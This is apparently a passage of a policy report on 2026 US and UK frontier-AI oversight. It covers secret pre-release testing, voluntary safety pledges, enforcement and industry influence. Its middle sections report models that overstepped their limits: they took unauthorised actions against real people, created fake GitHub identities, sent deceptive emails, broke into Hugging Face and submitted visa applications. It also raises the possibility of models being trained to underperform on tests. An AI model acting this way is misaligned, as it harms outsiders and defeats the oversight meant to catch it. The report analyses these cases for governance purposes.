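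Officials presented that text at the White House on 4 August. Microsoft and various smaller companies also attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so attendees had to rely on memory afterwards.

Outsiders know the contents only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One of Axios' sources later summed up the definition as the government telling developers that they know when they are building a frontier model.

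During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Various officials would conduct the review, so no single office would be responsible for the verdict. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch, which makes the results more relevant to the version customers will get but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

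The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan reads this as a limit on the company's own staff, and notes that earlier governance proposals often overlooked the use of unreleased models inside companies. Such use matters because an unreleased model had been involved in OpenAI's break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Nolan's reading is right, the framework asks companies to give up weeks of their engineers' work with their best model.

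The framework has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, even though the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks before. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

The text leaves out open models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them once they are released. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang favours open models, sent staff to the meetings. Huang had seen Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing doesn't show that he asked for the exclusion. Officials had an obvious reason of their own, because a review before release protects little once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards.

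Smaller developers objected that customers might prefer "government-approved" models, and they also had concerns about taking part in the review. Some companies that release open-weight models couldn't tell whether they were allowed to submit them. Others feared that firms left out of the briefing would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it, Semafor reported in August 2026. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Safety groups, by contrast, wanted the text published so that they could judge whether it was strict enough.

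In response, an administration official told Axios that the government was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading developers. Asked about secrecy, the official said the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. OpenAI was more positive. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had hoped in a blog post for a national framework with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for releasing models safely and quickly, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The leaked accounts suggest that the companies got a timeline but not the criteria.

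### Who the testers answer to

While the security agencies were taking over the classified work, White House officials told the testing centre to stop releasing its evaluation reports, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. Some officials also complained that the new order gave another group work that the centre was already doing.

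Members of both parties in Congress objected. In a letter on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026). In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in a letter why the centre had reportedly taken down documents about its testing agreements. He also asked why it no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration had told it to study in its own AI Action Plan (Khanna, 2026).

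Khanna also asked about the centre's leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

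Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press (AP) that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's 8 November story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also describes critics who fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions or soften its findings to suit the industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It instead sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

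Neither story contains evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The Associated Press also reports an argument for the move, which is that closeness to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget is only $10 million a year. But the informality is a problem even if everyone behaves well. A written order would specify who may see a draft result and who may ask for changes, and Congress could question officials about it. Without one, a tester who hears that the White House would prefer gentler wording has no rule to cite. The president had also just signed the Joint Commitment with the largest developers, so his staff had a reason to hope for results that made those companies look responsible.

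The centre still publishes methods and assessments of Chinese models, so the Associated Press is too broad when it says in its opening lines that the centre has "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The recent list has no comparable assessments of new American models, which are the ones the testing agreements cover.

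### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar legal position to the US centre. The government created it in 2023 inside its science and technology department, without a statute of its own, so it too depended on developers' consent for access. In July 2025 the government published a voluntary memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which was not legally binding and included more technical information-sharing with the institute. According to Associated Press figures, the institute's annual budget is about eight times that of the US centre.

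The two bodies have often worked together. In the centre's early days, they jointly tested an American model before its release and published an account of the test. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The institute has also published findings that embarrassed American developers and itself. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests the month before. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. It is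 now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

That disclosure let outsiders see how the models behaved and what was wrong with the test. It also shows that a government tester can name a company's model in an unflattering report without being legally required to. But without such a requirement, the institute could stop publishing, as its American counterpart did when officials told it to. A firmer guarantee would need a legal duty to publish, or testers with more independence from ministers.

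### Approval without a veto

Officials who test a model under a voluntary agreement can't block its release. Companies and customers may still treat a good result as government approval. The release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how far they can rely on that approval.

Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite a person close to the company who said Anthropic had worked with the government to test the model and had "received its approval to deploy it". Trump's order, signed a week before the release, had ruled out requiring such approval. The company seems to have sought it anyway and taken the answer seriously.

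Three days after the release, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all destinations and all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. He feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models. Officials told Anthropic they knew of a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this method had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. It then disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

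Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that, according to one export-control expert, the Commerce Department had never used before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models over the internet and the export regulations don't control remote access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Nobody had tested the legal question in court when Lutnick withdrew the controls. He did so after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

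The approval therefore gave Anthropic no legal protection. The claim of approval also comes from one unnamed person with a reason to stress it, and the officials involved may have meant only that they had no objection at the time. If so, the misunderstanding is a drawback of the arrangement. Unlike a licence, an unwritten "yes" from a tester does not specify who granted the approval, on what terms or how they can revoke it.

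A bad result could have more force than a good one, because after June a developer who ignored officials' worries would know that the Commerce Department might stop the model within days of its release. Participation is formally voluntary, but refusing has become riskier, which supports Thierer's description of a licence in all but name. But the government has used this power against only one company, on doubtful legal grounds, and a threat that a court might strike down is weaker than a licence requirement that Congress has passed.

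Customers could also treat testing as approval. Many people choose cars based partly on government crash tests, which can influence sales without giving the government a veto over each model because the results are public. Buyers of AI models can't see the results or the standard, so if a company advertises that the government has reviewed its model, they can't tell whether it did well, did badly or merely took part. Testing of this kind may therefore reward participation more than safety, which gives the developers left out of the briefing a fair reason to complain.

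After the episode, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). This would replace the agreement with something close to a licence. The company would gain predictability and perhaps the kind of advantage over smaller rivals that Stigler described.

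### What secrecy protects

The White House has not explained why it kept the framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". One could still reasonably defend the secrecy on three grounds.

Security is the most obvious reason for secrecy. A published test can help attackers. It can also stop working, because developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without changing the models' real abilities. Protecting trade secrets is another reason. A company that submits an unreleased model reveals what the model can do and roughly when it will launch, and both are valuable to rivals. The executive order therefore calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection.

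The third ground is candour, because companies hand over models with their safeguards removed and may admit to weaknesses they haven't yet fixed. If they expected to read about these in the newspapers, they might send safer-looking versions or stop taking part, and an agency with no power to compel them would learn less. The risk is real, but the record so far suggests it is modest. In its early days, the centre published joint test results with the British institute, and the companies kept working with the centre and more signed up.

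All three arguments apply better to the test items than to the method. An agency can publish what it measures, how many attempts a model gets, which tools the model may use and what happens if it crosses the threshold, while keeping the targets and questions secret. Medical examiners similarly publish a syllabus but not the exam. In the earlier example of a cyber test that allowed one attempt and no tools, an outside researcher could have found the fault from the method alone.

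Both governments already work this way in part. The US centre is taking public comments on its draft guide, and in 2024 the British institute publicly released Inspect, its evaluation software. Their joint report on Kimi K3 named a dangerous weakness in a model that anyone could download, which would be hard to justify if security alone explained the silence about American models. Confidentiality is a better explanation, since the centre depends on agreements with American developers for early access and had no such agreement to protect with Moonshot.

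One drawback of publishing a testing method is that a developer who knows the exact threshold can aim just below it, for example by training a model to do badly on the abilities that the test measures. Officials could reasonably keep the threshold classified, as the executive order requires. But most of what outsiders wanted to learn from the August framework was which models it covers, who reviews them, who the trusted partners are and what a company must do after a bad result. Officials could answer most of these questions without revealing any test items. The order did not classify the framework, and a journalist or rival company could still try to obtain it through a records request.

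## Voluntary pledges signed with governments

In a public pledge, a company promises in writing, to a government or alongside one, to run its business in a certain way. No statute requires the promise. A testing agreement, by contrast, covers one company's dealings with one agency. AI developers have signed several public pledges since 2023, including the Joint Commitment of September 2026.

Pledges fall between self-regulation, where companies set and enforce their own rules, and co-regulation, where companies help write rules backed by statute. Duties that a legislature imposes outright are at the far end of this scale.

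| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | What a company risks by breaking it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | Criticism and lost customers | A developer's own safety policy |
| Public pledge | Companies, officials or both | The same, plus the government's displeasure | The Joint Commitment |
| Co-regulation | Companies and others, under a statute | An easier way to show that it obeys the law | The EU's Code of Practice |
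| Statutory duty | A legislature | A legal penalty | California's frontier AI act |

The same institution can belong in different rows depending on who backs it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had prompted the talks with a July essay proposing a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers, but it works under a federal statute, and a government commission approves its rules. The AI companies' body would be self-regulation if they set it up alone, but co-regulation if it had a similar statute behind it.

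### What the six companies promised

Six company leaders signed the one-page Joint Commitment: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed it. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed a White House pledge in 2023, are not among the six companies.

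The signers start from the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", a line quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each company then accepts four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

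1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment (how closely they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
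3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The staff who run the controls report to this committee, as do auditors from inside and outside the company, and its members make sure that the company deals with any problems.

The signers also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

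Large listed companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way, and American law has required much of this structure since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Its advantage is that a problem managers miss or hide can still reach the board through an auditor. But a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published accounting standards, and the Joint Commitment has no equivalent. The company decides what its controls should do, and the auditor checks whether they work "as intended".

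Suppose a developer plans to search its models' activity logs once a week for signs of hacking. The auditor confirms that staff do this every Monday, and the company passes. A model that breaks into another firm's network on a Tuesday could still go unnoticed for six days. A stricter company that planned hourly searches and sometimes missed one would get a worse report.

The second layer depends on how much power the internal team has. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger but couldn't make the company act on it. The signers promised to "empower" their teams but did not say whether a team may stop a training run or delay a release.

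The companies announced no penalty for breaking the pledge. Trump called it "morally binding" and gave two reasons to expect compliance: the companies themselves are "at stake" if something goes wrong, and they will be "policing each other". A developer blamed for a disaster could lose its business, but it may suffer little from smaller harms to outsiders. Rivals have the expertise to police one another and would gain from exposing a competitor, but they can't inspect each other's training runs. They may also hesitate because a scandal at one company could bring regulation on all of them.

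Trump's reason for not sending in officials instead, as Duball quotes him, was that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for somebody to come and get into them. The shortage of government expertise that gives companies their standing thus became an argument for letting them supervise themselves.

That argument has serious defenders. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes making models safer. Companies can also change a control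 within days of finding that it doesn't work, which an agency bound by rulemaking procedure cannot do. Zuckerberg called the pledge a start and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He argued that the leading developers' intentions have to match the public interest. He also pointed to the recent hacking incidents, and expects their consequences to grow as models improve. This objection is stronger than a complaint about vague wording, because more precise steps would still let each developer choose how much risk to accept on behalf of people outside the company.

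### From a board of ten to the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump suggested that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Rugaber and colleagues report that he also planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement, which would give the companies a say in choosing their own overseer. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the committee as a board to police the safety of AI tools. Trump did not name possible members, so it was unclear whether the committee would include company executives or be covered by open-meeting law.

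In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission the same year. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that the Force coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. That job is wider than overseeing one pledge, and Trump gave it to officials rather than an outside board.

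The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Officials discussed no new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported the meeting.

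That week the Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" after incidents. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael took on building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The framework that the White House had kept private in August lacked a process for public incident reports. Under Michael's system, developers would report incidents to officials but not necessarily to anyone else.

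Clayton runs the working group on the Joint Commitment with Sean Cairncross, reportedly one of the officials who had told the US testing centre to stop releasing its evaluation reports. On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on the pledge's first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
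|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce its plan for technical safety controls, with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who would check compliance |

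News reports disagree about how firm these deadlines are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding but adds that any consequences of missing them are unknown. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the deadlines "official" and the accord behind them "nonbinding". According to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. With no known penalty, "official" seems the most accurate description.

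The schedule requires each company to hire an auditor by the end of the year but sets no date for completing an audit. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board committees are due to meet. Officials may therefore have to recommend how to govern frontier AI before they learn the results of the outside audits.

News coverage of the deadlines in the first week of December mentioned no auditor hired by any of the six under the pledge, and no new board committee. Some companies already had part of the structure. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety and security committee since 2024. A company with such a committee can meet the January deadline by adding an item to its agenda, which may be sensible but changes little.

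The December meeting also strengthened the companies' standing. Faisal reports that the Force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading developers founded in 2023. Just over nine weeks after signing a pledge about their own conduct, the six companies also helped the government reassure the public about national security. They and the White House jointly announced that recent advances in AI posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography.

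### How companies kept earlier promises

The Joint Commitment resembles a pledge that the Biden White House arranged three years earlier. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and let outsiders report weaknesses. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

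*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a rubric based on the eight commitments, counting only conduct they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

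A company could score zero here even if it guarded its model weights well, because security teams have good reasons not to publish their defences. The low scores still show that outsiders couldn't confirm most companies' compliance two years after the promise. An auditor hired under the Joint Commitment could see confidential evidence that these researchers couldn't. But none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, so a future scoring exercise might have the same problem.

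The gap between OpenAI's score and the average also suggests that signing the same pledge doesn't make companies behave alike. Many of the 2023 signers were not frontier developers, and some of the promises suited them poorly. The six signers of 2026 are more similar, though Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, so its place in a pledge about frontier models is less obvious.

Other pledges have varied in how easy they are to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but only its own staff may know whether a model came close to a threshold.

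In March 2026 technology companies pledged at the White House to cover their data centres' power costs, so that households wouldn't have to. State utility regulators already examine electricity rates, so they can check that promise against actual bills. At the September meeting Trump said executives had also agreed to win over communities near data centres by supporting local schools or helping to reduce energy costs.

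The newest pledge, from Britain, is the Dumfries House Principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed it in early December 2026, two months after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the ten principles. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They are also more general than the Joint Commitment, and for most of them it is hard to say what evidence would show that a company had broken them.

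### Two cases with law behind them

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but it covers duties that companies have by law whether or not they sign. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code explains how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

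OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it obeys the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Breaking the code isn't itself an offence, but a company that does so can no longer rely on it as evidence of compliance.

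Meta declined to sign the EU code but still has to obey the AI Act, whereas a company that declined to sign the Joint Commitment would have no duties under it. Because the Act applies whether or not a company signs the code, threatening to stay out gives a company less bargaining power with officials.

California's legislature passed a law that holds AI companies to promises they write themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House ceremony. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate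 against employees who raise serious safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The act requires a company's framework to explain how it handles matters such as outside assessment and internal governance, but it leaves most of the substance to the company, which can set modest goals. A company worried about penalties has a reason to promise less, and the maximum fine is small for one with billions of dollars in revenue. But breaking a promise in the framework is illegal, so if one of the six signers describes its new auditor and board committee there, California could enforce commitments that the White House cannot.

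Private plaintiffs have also begun to use California's laws. A class action over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face accuses the company of violating the state's computer-fraud statute. According to Duball, the plaintiffs also cite the frontier AI act to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the model acted autonomously.

### Whether pledges keep stronger rules away

Critics of voluntary pledges often argue that they pre-empt regulation. Lawyers use the word for a federal law that overrides state law, but here it means heading off a law before anyone passes it. The argument has three premises:

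1. Public alarm about AI would otherwise lead legislators to pass binding rules.
2. A signed pledge makes the public and legislators feel less need for such rules.
3. The pledge protects people less well than the rules would have.

If all three are true, the pledge leaves people worse off than if nobody had signed it.

The last premise is the easiest to defend. The Joint Commitment has no penalty, no standard for its controls and no requirement to publish results. Almost any statute a worried legislature passed would include at least one of the three. A badly written law could be worse than the pledge, for example by requiring a fixed test that developers soon learn to pass, but critics of the pledge needn't defend every possible law.

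Some evidence suggests that the pledge reduced the demand for rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson stood beside Trump and praised commitments that set "expectations" for the industry. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated the accord as "mission accomplished", in Basu's description. The pledge may have slowed the push for law, but it didn't stop it, and the pressure seems to have grown over the next two months. In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the Force to set strong security standards for autonomous AI agents. In early December Bill Gates asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own views on regulation.

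The premise about what legislators would otherwise have done is the weakest, at least for Congress in autumn 2026. The pledge can't have displaced a law there, because none was going to pass. Although 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, Congress was already deadlocked and Trump opposed federal AI legislation. Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive".

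The argument could become stronger in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. If a majority then favours a frontier AI bill, opponents can reply that the companies have hired auditors and that legislators should wait for the results. Members of Congress who want a federal law to override state AI rules could also cite the pledge as a reason California's act is unnecessary. The success of either tactic will depend partly on whether the companies support a bill or use the accord as a reason to oppose one. The companies also have ways to influence the president's choice. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, though this doesn't show that the gift affected Trump's view of AI legislation.

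Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, objects that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers can reduce the risks. A company that spends an extra month testing its controls may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a pledge without penalties doesn't remove the temptation to skip the testing. Supporters can answer that a joint pledge helps with this problem because all six rivals accept the cost of auditing. But that works only if each company believes the others are keeping their word, which is difficult when none of them has to publish an audit.

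Defenders also argue that pledges provide a baseline for later legislation. The companies that signed in 2023 intended their commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government, though Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Seoul pledge has a more lasting successor in a California law, enacted 16 months later, that makes publishing the kind of safety framework companies promised there a legal duty. Legislators could see from existing frameworks that the duty was practical, and developers that had already published one couldn't easily call it impossible.

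A baseline can also limit later law if legislators simply copy it. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the signers were already taking some of the steps in the Joint Commitment or had already promised them. If Congress made those four layers compulsory, the six companies would have little to change, while a smaller developer would have to pay for an auditor and find independent directors. Stigler expected established firms to welcome this kind of rule. Congress could avoid favoring them by applying the rule only to the largest developers, as California did with its revenue threshold, and by writing the standards that the pledge lacks.

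### Enforcing a public promise

Courts and agencies can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise even if Congress never writes it into law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including misleading claims about matters that affect customers' choices. Facebook made many of its early privacy promises voluntarily, but in 2011 the FTC accused the company of deceiving users by breaking them. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order.

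The same approach could apply to only some of the Joint Commitment's wording. "Robust internal controls" is probably too vague for anyone to prove false, but an agency can check whether a company hired an external auditor by 31 December. The December schedule therefore made the pledge easier to enforce, although it added no penalty. The phrase "will aim" makes it harder to enforce, because a company that tried and failed to find an auditor has kept its word.

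The strength of an FTC case would depend largely on what the company told its customers. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor checks its models but hadn't hired one, that would be a false claim about the product, and the FTC would have a fairly strong case. If the developer instead admitted that it had missed its deadline for hiring an auditor, the case would be much weaker, since customers would know the truth.

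The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Ferguson's position in the Super Intelligence Force could make an FTC case more likely, because he knows exactly what the companies promised, or less likely, because such a case would reflect badly on an accord he helps run. State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer-protection laws without waiting for the federal government.

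Investors can also sue a company over false statements in the prospectus it must publish to sell shares to the public. The statement has to concern something important, but in many cases investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing such a sale in autumn 2026, so any claim in its prospectus about audits or board oversight would carry more legal risk than its signature at the White House. Companies include warnings to protect themselves. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of possible catastrophic risks from its technology, which would make it harder for investors to argue that it had hidden the danger. A successful suit would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, but the owners of a network that a model had broken into would have to bring their own case.

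## Company executives and staff in public roles

AI companies sign pledges and testing agreements, and some of their executives and engineers also work in government as advisers, officials or reserve officers. In these roles they can hear confidential plans and shape decisions while their savings, and sometimes their salaries, still depend on the industry.

The United States brought many company executives into government during the First World War. Officials needed people who knew how to produce steel, copper and explosives in quantity, and few civil servants did. The executives worked for a nominal dollar a year because federal law restricted the use of unpaid volunteers, and many kept drawing their company salaries. Early in the war, committees of manufacturers advised on government purchases from their own industries. Congress curbed that practice in the Lever Act of August 1917. Officials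 then had each industry choose a committee to represent it, while sections of the War Industries Board represented the government. The separation was incomplete because dollar-a-year men from the same industries ran many of those sections.

### Four kinds of role

Today's appointments differ mainly in how far the person leaves the company behind.

| Role | Time and pay | Main limit on conflicts | Case |
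|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid adviser | Occasional meetings, no salary | Depends on whether the adviser is legally an official | The president's science council |
| Part-time official | Up to 130 days a year, often alongside a private job | The conflict-of-interest statute, with lighter rules on outside pay | David Sacks |
| Full-time official | A regular post, with no private pay for government work | The full statute, plus limits on contacts after leaving | Elizabeth Kelly |
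| Military or seconded appointee | Reserve duty or a temporary loan, keeping the company job | The statute, plus the programme's own rules | Detachment 201 |

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Trump named the first 13 in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and investor Marc Andreessen among them. Jacob Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, describes the council's members as volunteers from outside the federal government. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and one university researcher.

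President Trump's tech advisory council included Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Larry Ellison, but not Elon Musk or Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Two years earlier, the AI safety and security board of President Biden's Department of Homeland Security had included Altman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, alongside civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials, but neither Zuckerberg nor Musk. The Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025. A seat on such a body gives a company standing only as long as the president wants its advice, and a developer without a seat may have to follow rules that its rivals advised on.

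Officials can also decide that executives have become a political burden. Rowe (2026) reports in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House called off the panel three days after the November 2026 midterm elections, but also describes the change as a delay. Democrats had just won sweeping victories, and the headline described the results as "anti-AI". Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict such a retreat once voters start paying attention.

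Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US testing centre and led it when it signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic. She left the government in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, argues that such hires help AI companies win weak regulation and lucrative contracts (Dardari, 2026, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*). But a company might also hire a former official for her knowledge of the subject, and the hire alone doesn't show which reason mattered.

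### When an official has to stay out of a decision

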